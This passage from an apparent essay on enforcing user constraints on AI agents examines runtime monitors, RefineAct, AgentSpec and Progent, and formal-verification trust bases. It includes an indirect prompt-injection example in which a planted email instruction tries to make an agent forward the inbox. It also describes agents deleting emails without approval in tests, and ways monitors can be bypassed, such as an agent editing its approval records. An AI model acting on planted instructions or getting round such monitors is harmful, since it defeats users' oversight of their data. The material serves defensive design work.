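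2. It has no information about the future. If the run so far breaks the rule, the monitor has to halt it, even if a later step might have put things right, because the program may stop before taking that step.
3. It has to intervene at some definite moment, so it can only reject a run after a finite number of steps.

Any requirement that fits all three is a safety property. A monitor that only watches and halts can therefore enforce only safety properties.

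For the approval rule, the monitor keeps a set A of approved messages, which starts empty, and reacts to three kinds of event:

- **approve(m):** add m to A.
- **revoke(m):** remove m from A.
- **delete(m):** allow the call if m is in A, and otherwise halt the agent.

A is stored outside the conversation, so compaction can't affect it. In the test inbox modelled on Yue's case, the user never approved anything, so this monitor would have blocked every deletion in all 30 sessions where the agent deleted emails.

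Monitors also combine easily, since requiring an action to pass several of them enforces all their rules. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule than the user asked for, because forbidding additional runs never violates a safety property.

A monitor still can't enforce some safety properties. For example, it can't enforce "Delete each message within an hour of its approval", because halting the agent doesn't stop time from passing. Schneider makes the same point about a limit on how long a program may have to wait for a resource. A monitor can enforce the limit if it is measured in program steps, but not if it is measured in seconds. More generally, a monitor can prevent only the events it controls. If the user's phone deletes a message directly on the server, a monitor between the agent and its tools can't stop the deletion.

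### Monitors that hold back or add actions

Halting the agent at the first mistake is crude. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied monitors that can also suppress an action and let the program continue, or insert an action of their own. An edit automaton can do both. The monitor's output must always obey the rule, and if a run already obeyed the rule, the monitor must preserve the run's meaning.

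How much these powers add depends on whether the monitor may delay actions. If it must pass on each permitted action before the program takes its next step, and the program may attempt actions in any order, an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties, just like a monitor that can only halt the program. Suppose a run breaks a rule now but would satisfy it after one more step. The monitor must change something immediately, because the run may end there. If the program then takes the missing step, the monitor has altered a run that it should have left alone.

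A monitor that is allowed to delay actions can enforce any property of finite runs that a program can check, as long as doing nothing satisfies the property. It holds actions back until the whole sequence satisfies the property, then releases them together. In one of Ligatti and colleagues' examples, customers at a market must pay for the apples they take, either before or after taking them. The monitor holds back whichever action comes first until the other follows, then lets both through.

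*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extends the same researchers' theory to runs that never end. It shows that a monitor can enforce some liveness properties, such as the rule that a program that does anything must eventually carry out an audit. The monitor holds back all the program's actions until the audit occurs. A monitor still cannot enforce a requirement that the program eventually stop.

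A monitor can hold an action back only if nothing outside the monitor has to respond to it in the meantime. For example, it can't hold back an email if the program needs to read the reply before the monitor can determine whether the email should be sent. Deletions are easier to postpone. The monitor can tell the agent that the deletion is waiting for approval, then delete the message once the user agrees. If the monitor instead reported that the message had already been deleted, it would also have to hide the message from every later search.

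### Three requirements, three answers

Either kind of monitor can enforce the approval rule, but neither can make the agent complete the task. A monitor that inserts actions could delete approved messages that the agent missed, since that step is mechanical, but it couldn't draw up a sensible list of suggestions. The theorem about delayed actions doesn't help, because it assumes that doing nothing satisfies the requirement, and here doing nothing leaves the user without any suggestions.

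Secrecy is defined by comparing different runs of a program, so a monitor that checks one run at a time cannot enforce it exactly. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent information flow enforce a stricter rule instead, such as a ban on sending anything after reading a file.

A system that tracks where data comes from can apply finer rules than a sandbox that only permits or forbids sending email. In CaMeL, a plan written in a restricted form of Python determines the tool calls. Untrusted text, such as the contents of an email, can supply values for the plan but can't add steps to it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a layer outside the model that checks each call according to where its data came from. This layer could block an email whose text came from a medical message and allow one whose text came from a newsletter.

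Such a check still only approximates secrecy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that several features of Python, including its error handling, make plans hard to analyse and prevent strong guarantees about information flow. The record of where data came from would also have to cover decisions based on that data, such as declining a meeting because of a hospital appointment. The monitor would then block many replies the user would consider harmless.

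### Deriving the rules from the request

Users rarely supply exact rules for a monitor to enforce. RefineAct, the system by Batole and colleagues, derives them from the request in three stages:

1. A language model writes the goal, its parameters and labels for the constraints as a single statement in Prolog, a programming language for logical facts and rules. A Prolog interpreter checks the form, and the model has up to three retries.
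2. A second model call turns the goal into numbered steps, each using one tool. Every step has a precondition and a postcondition, and a later step's precondition is normally an earlier step's postcondition, as in the sequence law of the refinement calculus. The model can also mark steps that need the user's confirmation and list risky text patterns, such as "rm -rf /", a command that deletes everything on a disk.
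3. Before each action runs, a verifier searches its input for the risky patterns and checks that earlier steps have established its precondition.

The check has four possible outcomes. The table gives their shares among the 1,081 actions that agents proposed in the evaluation.

| Outcome | Reason | What follows | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | The precondition holds and nothing is marked as risky | The action runs | 50.7% |
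| Approved with constraints | The precondition holds, but the step or a pattern calls for consent | RefineAct adds a confirmation for this one call, then the action runs | 21.4% |
| Revision required | A precondition is missing, or the agent declares the task finished too early | The agent receives an explanation and tries again | 27.0% |
| Action rejected | The input matches a forbidden pattern | The agent has to look for a safer way | 0.9% |

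The evaluation used 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools. Agents committed a safety violation in 77% of tasks without the verifier and 39% with it. With the verifier, the average score for how well they completed the task rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3, and the average time per task increased from 33.7 to 53.8 seconds.

Safety measures often make agents less useful, so the higher completion score is surprising. The feedback probably explains much of the increase. Most blocked actions were steps in the wrong order, and a message such as "check the balance first" gives the agent its next step. Agents produced an acceptable action after 198 of the 292 revision requests (68%). The rate was 95% for software development but only 51% for smart-home devices and robots. However, the paper names GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model in some places and the stronger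 o1 in another, so a difference between models may account for part of the improvement.

### How a rule gets lost inside the checker

One of Batole and colleagues' examples loses a constraint between the first two stages. The request is "Transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000." The first stage records the $1,000 threshold. The plan's first step checks the balance and has the postcondition that the balance is known, which is also the precondition of the second step, transferring the money. Neither step requires the balance to exceed $1,000, so the verifier will find the precondition satisfied even if the balance is $600. The plan asks the user to confirm the transfer, but the user then has to remember the condition.

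A proof in the refinement calculus would have exposed the gap, because knowing the balance doesn't guarantee that it is high enough. RefineAct uses the calculus's rules for dividing up a goal but checks only the syntax of the resulting plan, so its guarantee depends on a language model having written the right conditions.

The verifier also takes a step's postcondition from the plan and doesn't keep a full model of the outside world. If the inbox plan gives the step "show suggestions" the postcondition "user has approved", the verifier will treat the suggestions as approved once they have been shown. Confirmations in the simulated tests have a similar weakness, because the step that RefineAct inserts already states that the call is approved, apparently without a real person having approved it. The tests therefore don't measure how often users would have refused.

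Matching risky actions as text is simple and works well when the danger has a recognisable form, as with commands that erase files. Failures in software development fell from 88% to 40%, the largest drop of the five categories. But a text pattern matches an action's wording rather than its effect. The pattern "delete" would flag a harmless search for emails containing that word but miss an "export" call that removes the originals.

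RefineAct also lets an agent carry out the last version of an action after three failed attempts to revise it, unless the action is to declare the task finished. This may have happened rarely, because most unsuccessful retries involved declaring the task finished. Still, a monitor that allows an action after enough failed attempts doesn't enforce its rule. If the action is a deletion, the agent should stop and wait for the user.

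The remaining failure rate of 39% is too high for an agent with access to a real mailbox. The rate was 30% for communication and for data management, the categories closest to the inbox task. It was almost 50% for finance and for smart-home devices and robots. Batole and colleagues attribute the higher rates to conditions that are hard to express in logic, such as multi-stage authorization. Stricter enforcement would do little to prevent a harm that none of the rules describes.

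### Rules that people write

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets people write the rules themselves. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. For example, a rule might require asking the user before any bank transfer if the recipient is not a family member. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action, or have the language model reconsider. The last response is the weakest because it returns the decision to the model.

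With handwritten rules, AgentSpec intercepted over 90% of risky programs that a coding agent tried to run. With such rules, a simulated robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks in ten categories, compared with up to 79% of those in a category without the rules. Its success on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.62% to 54.26%. The test conditions were favourable because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of risk that they then tested.

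OpenAI's o1 model also wrote rules after seeing some examples. For the robot, 95.56% of the cases its rules flagged were real hazards, but the rules missed about 29% of the hazards. For programs, its rules caught 87.26% of the risky ones. Rules written by newer models would probably miss fewer cases, but a person would still have to look for any missing rules.

In the robot example, one rule permits pouring water only onto listed objects, such as houseplants. A laptop is not on the list, so the robot stops. A list of allowed objects is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it excludes objects that nobody thought of.

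### Permissions that grow only with approval

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to tool calls. A Progent policy lists which tools the agent may call and with which arguments, and blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the first policy from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

In one example, a user asks an agent running with Progent to do what an email from Alice says. At first the agent is allowed only to search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted on Slack, a messaging service, so the model proposes permission to read mail and post messages. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting permission to messages sent to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. This is an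 indirect prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in data redirect an agent. The permissions don't include sending email, so Progent blocks the call.

The model that updates the policy might also fall for the planted instruction. An automated solver therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one. Let P and P′ be the sets of calls that the old and new policies allow. If

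P′ ⊆ P,

Progent applies the change automatically unless P′ adds permissions, in which case somebody has to approve it. The agent's permissions can then never grow without approval, a guarantee that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. For this guarantee to hold, changes that remove some permissions and add others must also require approval.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's updates may loosen the rules when a tool result contains hostile text. The solver's check answers this objection if a careful person approves the additions, but not when Progent approves every addition automatically, which it can also do. The paper also raises two limitations that still apply. Progent checks only tool calls, not the text an agent writes to its user, and its guarantee is only as good as its policy.

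The approval rule fits this design well. The policy would allow delete(m) only for messages on a list that starts empty, and each approval by the user would add one message to the list. The agent could propose additions but not approve them.

The published results of the three systems are hard to compare, because each measured a different kind of failure.

| System | Who writes the rules | What the test counted | Without | With |
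|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineAct | A language model, for each task | Simulated tasks with a safety violation | 77% | 39% |
| AgentSpec | People, in advance | Hazardous robot tasks completed | 0% to 79%, by category | 0% |
| Progent | A language model, with approval for additions | Successful attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Progent | The same | Successful attacks in the ASB benchmark | 70.3% | 3.9% |

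Progent's low figures concern attackers who try to make an agent do something unrelated to its task, which a list of permitted calls is good at stopping. But an agent that deletes too early in a clean-up is using a tool the task requires, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a model-written policy would stop it. RefineAct's tests are closer to this problem, and its results are much less impressive.

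### What the monitor has to observe

A correct rule can still give the wrong verdict if the monitor receives the wrong events. Barke and Murali warn that one run can yield several event logs, and that monitors reading them may disagree about whether the agent broke a rule. Their example of a resource passed to a sub-agent has a counterpart in the inbox:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The user approves the deletion of message m |
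| 10:01 | The agent hands the deletion to a sub-agent |
| 10:02 | The user revokes the approval |
| 10:03 | The mail server deletes m |

Two monitors can apply the same rule correctly and reach different results if their logs record a deletion at different points. If the log records the deletion when the agent delegates it, the sequence is approve(m), delete(m), revoke(m), which follows the rule. If the log records it when the server performs it, the sequence is approve(m), revoke(m), delete(m), which breaks the rule.

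Barke and Murali conclude that the procedure for turning a run into a log needs its own careful definition, much as a trace relation does. For deletions, the server's log is the better choice, because the user cares about when the message disappears. A monitor at the server could also still have refused the deletion at 10:03. Schneider gives another reason to put the monitor there. If all the events a rule mentions occur in one component, enforcing the rule in that component requires trusting only that component. But approvals come from the user's screen, so they need a route to the server that the agent cannot write to.

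The monitor also has to observe every relevant action. Schneider explains that a rule against sending messages works only if someone has identified every way of sending one, including any deep inside the system. The agent must also be unable to change the monitor or its records. If the agent can edit the file of approved messages, the approval rule again depends on the agent's good behaviour.

### Between the check and the action

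Conditions may change after the monitor checks an action and before the action takes effect. Barke and Murali describe a calendar agent that finds a free slot early in a conversation and books it much later, when the slot may no longer be free. They recommend treating each observation as evidence that expires.

Suppose a user approves deleting an email conversation that consists of three newsletters from a shop. Before the agent acts, the shop sends a receipt, and the mail service files it in the same conversation. A monitor that compares only the conversation's identifier will allow the deletion, which will also remove the receipt. The approval should name individual messages instead. If the agent must delete the conversation as a whole, the server should confirm that it is unchanged and delete it in a single operation, so that nothing can change in between.

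The action can change as well. The study of Windows machines found that software between the agent and the receiving program sometimes alters shell commands. A monitor that reads a command before it is altered may approve one command while the computer runs another. This is another reason to check the action as close as possible to the point where it takes effect.

### Harmless steps that add up

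Actions that are each permitted can together break a rule. Barke and Murali mention purchases that each look reasonable but together exceed the budget, meetings that overlap, and private information that reaches the wrong person after several steps. A monitor can enforce the budget by keeping a running total and blocking any purchase that would push it over the limit. AgentSpec's conditions can refer to the whole run so far, so they could express such a rule.

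The record a monitor needs may in theory grow without limit, but Schneider expects practical rules to need only modest memory. The approval rule needs one entry for each approved message. Secrecy is harder to monitor because no simple total measures how much somebody has learned. Three separate emails might mention a changed diet, a free Tuesday every fortnight and a cancelled holiday. Each could pass a content check, but a colleague who reads all three might guess the diagnosis.

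A monitor's late or mistaken verdict does more harm when nobody can undo the action. In Barke and Murali's example, an agent tries to issue a refund before the customer has returned the goods. The monitor blocks the refund, and the agent asks for confirmation of the return instead. But once an email that violates a constraint has gone out, no later step can repair the violation, and the agent can only stop or alert somebody. When the monitor lacks the information to decide, it makes sense to let reversible actions proceed and hold irreversible ones.

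### When users stop reading

Most of these designs pass difficult cases to the user, which works only as long as the user reads the requests. Shi and colleagues reject asking about every tool call because it takes too much effort and removes the benefit of having an agent. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates needed approval. RefineAct called for confirmation of 231 actions in 144 tasks, or about 1.6 per task, which seems tolerable. But clearing out an inbox could require hundreds of confirmations if the user has to approve each message.

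False alarms make the problem worse. AgentSpec flagged 333 programs for inspection, and the researchers judged 58 of them harmless. In four of the 25 risk categories, every program they inspected was harmless. Someone who gets several false alarms in a row will probably start approving requests without looking.

No monitor can tell from the trace whether the user read the question, because approve(m) looks the same either way. If the user clicks through four hundred requests without reading them and loses a receipt, the agent has still formally followed the approval rule.

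Grouping the requests reduces their number, but a user can easily miss a receipt in a list of four hundred newsletters. The monitor could present the newsletters as one group and separately list any message that differs, such as one that has an attachment or comes from someone the user has written to. The study of access rules, which gave reviewers precise summaries in plain language, found that wording matters too.

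The monitor should also write the question that asks the user for confirmation, based on the call it is about to allow. If the agent wrote the question, the user might approve "tidy up old promotions" when the call would delete everything from the shop, including the receipts. RefineAct's confirmations include the exact tool call and cover only that call.

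## What a guarantee for the whole chain depends on

Even if a monitor asks the user a precisely worded question, the request passes through many other steps that could alter it. Whether a constraint still holds at the end depends on how the guarantees for the individual steps combine.

Proved steps combine without weakening the guarantee, however many there are, if each step guarantees at least what the next one assumes. The proofs of CompCert's compiler passes combine this way. Suppose instead that one step's proof guarantees that the user approved every message on a deletion list, but the next step's proof assumes that the user also has not revoked any of those approvals. Both proofs can be valid, yet the agent may still delete a message whose approval the user has revoked.

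### Adding up failure rates

Most of an agent's steps come without a proof and fail at some rate. Let pᵢ be the probability that step i breaks the constraint. A basic result in probability, the union bound, gives

P(at least one step breaks it) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

The bound holds whether or not the failures are independent. If they are, the chance that the constraint is preserved through the whole chain is exactly (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). A step proved to preserve the constraint adds nothing to the sum as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

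The four translations from words to execution and one compaction make five steps. A large inbox might take 200 rounds of the agent's loop. The table gives the chance that the constraint survives the whole chain.

| Chain | Each step succeeds | Failures never coincide | Failures are independent | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 99% | 95% | 95.1% | 99% |
| 200 steps | 99.9% | 80% | 81.9% | 99.9% |

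The inbox experiment modelled on Yue's case had a limit of 800 rounds. Over that many independent rounds, the 81.9% would fall to 45%. For the union bound to guarantee 99% over 200 rounds, the probability of failure in each round must be at most 1 in 20,000. A developer would need about 60,000 independent trials without a failure to establish that rate with 95% confidence.

Failures in successive steps do less damage when they coincide, but failures by a writer and a checker do more. Suppose 5% of a model's scripts break a rule and a checker misses 10% of the bad ones. If the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the writer's, 0.5% of all scripts are bad and pass the check. Now suppose the same model writes and checks the scripts, and half of its bad scripts result from misreading the request in a way it repeats when checking. It misses all of those and 10% of the others, so 2.75% of all scripts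 are bad and pass.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) explain in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* why verification normally provides redundancy. Verified code can violate a proved property only if the code contains a mistake and the specification or verifier contains another that happens to hide it. When one model writes both the code and the specification, a single misreading of the request can cause both mistakes. The DevIntent experiment suggests this is a serious risk, since programs that one model wrote for the same request usually either all violated a hidden requirement or all met it. A model from another developer might share fewer of these misreadings, but only the user knows what the request meant.

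### A check at the last step

For a safety property such as the approval rule, one can avoid most of this arithmetic by checking each action just before it takes effect. Let E be the set of traces that can actually happen in the mailbox, M the set that the monitor's rule allows, and C the set that keeps the constraint as the user meant it. If

E ⊆ M and M ⊆ C, then E ⊆ C.

The guarantee holds if somebody captured the user's constraint correctly as a rule and the monitor enforces that rule. It does not depend on the plan, the summaries or the script. If the chance of capturing the rule wrongly is 1% and the chance that the monitor fails during the run is 0.1%, the total risk is at most 1.1%, whether the agent takes five rounds or 800. However, the rule has to reach the monitor without passing through the agent's working history. If the agent reads the rule out of a compacted summary and passes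 it on, the guarantee also depends on whether the earlier steps preserved the rule.

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) made a similar argument about computer networks in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. Their example is a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. The data can change when A reads its disk, when software copies the data in memory, when the network carries it or when B writes it to disk. The program can check the finished copy with a checksum, a short value calculated from the file's contents, instead of trying to perfect every stage. B reads its copy back from disk, recalculates the checksum and sends it to A. If it doesn't match the original file's checksum, the program can start again.

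Checking each stage separately may not be enough, as a failure on a network at MIT showed. The network used a checksum on every hop between gateways, the computers that linked its local networks, so programmers assumed that transmission was reliable. But one gateway developed a fault that swapped two bytes about once per million bytes as it copied data within its memory, where no checksum protected the data. The fault corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to find the errors by comparing the files with old listings by hand.

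For the inbox, a monitor must check an email before it goes out, because trying again afterwards doesn't bring it back. B can check its copy after the transfer because A still has the original.

The steps in between still affect how well the agent works. If a network drops one message in a hundred, a file of 500 messages will arrive complete less than 1% of the time, so a program with only a final check would have to start again many times. Saltzer and colleagues therefore recommend making the lower levels fairly reliable for speed, without trying to make them perfect. Similarly, if the monitor works, an agent that keeps forgetting the approval rule can't delete anything without approval, but it will waste time on calls that the monitor blocks. Keeping the rule in its context still helps the agent finish the job.

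### Why this doesn't work for goals or secrecy

A final check can reject a bad result but can't correct it. Retrying works for file transfers because faults are rare and a second attempt usually avoids them. But a model that has misunderstood "clear out my inbox" will probably misunderstand it again, and no checksum can identify a sensible list of suggestions. Achieving the goal therefore depends on every step that contributes to it.

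A check can still confirm that every approved message has left the inbox, which is the mechanical part of the goal. It should examine the mailbox itself rather than rely on a report that the delete call arrived. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, confirmed every message it delivered, but this was little help to applications because the receiving computer might crash before acting on the message.

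Secrecy is harder because information can leave at almost any step. All deletions happen at the mail server, but a web search for a drug's name reveals information before the agent writes an email. A check at the last step comes too late, and even a monitor on every outgoing message can only approximate secrecy. Saltzer and colleagues also treat leaks as a separate problem. They argue that applications should encrypt their own data, but that the network may also need to encrypt all traffic, since neither measure fully replaces the other and a misbehaving program might deliberately send out something it shouldn't.

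### The trusted base

The trusted base of a guarantee is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold and that the guarantee does not itself check. For the approval rule with a monitor, it includes:

- the rule, as somebody wrote it down
- the screen that shows the user a message and returns their answer
- the record of approvals
- the monitor's code, unless somebody has proved it correct
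- the permissions that stop the agent from reaching the mailbox by another route
- the mail server, the operating system and the hardware

The language model is not on the list, which is the main advantage of this design. Without a monitor, the model and everything it reads would be part of the trusted base.

Fonseca and colleagues examined how trusted bases fail in practice. They found 16 bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which keeps copies of data on several servers and comes with a machine-checked proof.

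| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects verified code to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one |
| Specification | 2 | An assertion repeated a condition the program had just tested, so it could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the prover crashed, a build tool reported that the program had passed |
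| Verified protocols, the rules by which servers coordinate | 0 | |

The researchers searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs. By contrast, a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. Still, the location of the bugs is good evidence that the proofs worked. The faulty parts usually had a few hundred lines of code, a tiny fraction of the trusted base, so it makes sense to concentrate testing there. The researchers' testing tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

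Two of these bugs have close counterparts in a monitor. When one Verdi server failed to open its backup file during recovery, it continued without the data, as if no backup existed. A monitor that can't open its list of revoked approvals might likewise continue as if the user had revoked nothing. Treating an unreadable list of approved messages as empty is harmless, because an empty list blocks every deletion. The other bug was in the build tool that treated a crash as success. A monitor could do the same when its own check crashes, so it should block the call whenever the check fails to finish.

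One of the specification bugs led to a disagreement. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that a server could carry out the same request twice, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that their specification had never ruled out duplicate execution. Anyone who relied on the proof without reading the specification closely could have assumed that it did.

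### A proof that reaches the machine code

seL4, the operating-system kernel whose source code comes with a proof, shows how small a trusted base can become. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. Its proofs connect security properties to a specification, the specification to the C code and, on some processors, the C code to the machine code. The original proof covered about 10,000 lines of C and assembly, took 200,000 lines and assumed that the compiler was correct, as Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013), in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, recount. They applied translation validation to the compiled kernel, which removed the need to trust the compiler.

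The project publishes the remaining assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

- About 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors are correct.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a valid state.
- The developers identified all the conditions under which the kernel's own use of virtual memory is safe.
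- Devices that can write to memory directly don't overwrite the kernel.
- For secrecy, the model includes every channel through which information can leak.
- The logic is consistent, and the proof checker accepted only valid proofs.

The developers know that the secrecy assumption is false. The proof covers information stored in the kernel but not what a program can learn by measuring time.

According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since the developers completed the proof in 2009. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. This is the project's own record, but it agrees with what Fonseca and colleagues found in other systems.

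### Assumptions about the world

Even a perfect kernel or monitor controls only what happens inside the computer, while the user cares about what happens to their messages. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates three descriptions. The requirement R is what the customer wants to be true in the world. The specification S describes how the machine behaves where it meets the world. The environment assertion E states what is true of the world regardless of the machine. The machine meets the requirement if

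E, S ⊢ R,

meaning that R follows logically from E and S together.

One of Jackson's examples is a lift that has to stop level with a floor. The software's specification is to switch the motor off when a sensor comes on, 8.25 inches below the floor. Stopping level also depends on a fact about the world, that the car always rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. The car therefore comes to rest a quarter of an inch below the floor. If worn brakes let it rise 12 inches instead, it stops almost four inches too high, although the software still meets its specification.

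Suppose the inbox user requires that they can recover any message they deleted by mistake. The agent's specification is to use only the "move to bin" call and never the permanent one. This is enough only if the mail service has a bin, keeps messages there long enough for the user to notice a mistake, and lets nobody else empty it. If an employer's account erases deleted mail immediately, the user loses the message even though the agent meets its specification, and no proof about the agent alone could rule this out.

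Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020), in *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis*, analyse a 1993 Lufthansa flight in the same way. The requirement was that reverse thrust, which slows a plane after landing, be available only when the plane is moving on the runway. The software instead tested whether sensors detected the wheels turning. This test works as long as the wheels turn whenever the plane is moving on the runway, but a plane can slide on a wet runway with its wheels hardly turning.

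Jackson recommends building a specification from events that people can recognise reliably. "Flight" is a poor basic term for an airline's software, because it's unclear whether a cancelled flight counts or whether two legs on different planes are one flight. But it's clear whether somebody pressed a particular key. For the inbox, "the user pressed Approve for message 4127" is a good basic term, while "the user agreed" is not. Inferring agreement from the button press requires an assumption about the world, that the user read the message first.

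### Whether proofs apply to physical machines

Two critics argued that this gap undermines the idea of proving programs correct. In October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack when its radar picked up the rising moon. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith points out that a proof would not have prevented this false alarm. A proof compares a program with a specification, and people write both using the same simplified model of the world. If the model leaves out the moon, so do the program and the specification. Smith proposed saying that such proofs show "relative consistency" instead of correctness, because no theory covers the relation between the model and the world.

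Smith also describes a program that has to find two numbers that multiply to a given number. For 14, it returns 1 and 14. This meets the specification because its author forgot to exclude 1. The first inbox specification had a similar gap, because it left out where approvals come from.

The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that one can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs, which cause things to happen in physical machines. A completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was therefore, he wrote, "not even a theoretical possibility". Ten researchers objected in a letter to the journal, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), that nobody in the field claimed to offer an absolute guarantee. Fetzer replied that the computer scientists Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra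 had made such claims.

A cleverer objection, from Ladkin (2019) in *Fetzer*, is that some specifications are trivially true, so every program provably meets them, even on a real machine. This refutes the claim that such a proof is impossible, but a specification that permits everything doesn't help anyone who wants their messages kept.

The most useful reply is in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, where Barwise (1989) argues that program verification is applied mathematics. Engineers also prove theorems about models of bridges and planets, and rely on them to the extent that the models fit. Models of computers fit unusually well because people designed the machines to behave as the models describe. But Barwise agrees with Smith that a computer system also has to suit its surroundings and its users, and that these are far harder to model (in his view, much harder than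 the solar system).

Little disagreement remained once the anger had faded. Fetzer (1990), in *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*, accepted proofs as one of several ways to assess software, but denied that they should be the main one or that they can guarantee its performance. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, considers the original argument valid only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. But testing can miss faults too. In Paulson's example, a few test drives would not reveal that a car that drives beautifully might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

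More recent attacks on hardware support both sides. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) discusses Rowhammer, an attack that changes one memory cell by repeatedly accessing its neighbours. Many proofs assume that only writing to a cell can change it. Those proofs remain valid, but a computer vulnerable to Rowhammer lacks the protection they describe. According to Murray and van Oorschot, one benefit of a proof is that it concentrates the remaining doubt on its assumptions, so reviewers know where to look. They also warn that meeting the assumptions may restrict how people can use a system. If the approval guarantee assumes that no other program deletes mail, for example, the user may have to disconnect the mail app on their phone.

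An agent can test some assumptions before it starts. For example, it could create a message, move it to the bin and restore it. This test would show whether the account erases deleted mail immediately, but not that the service empties the bin after seven days or that the provider will change this rule next month.
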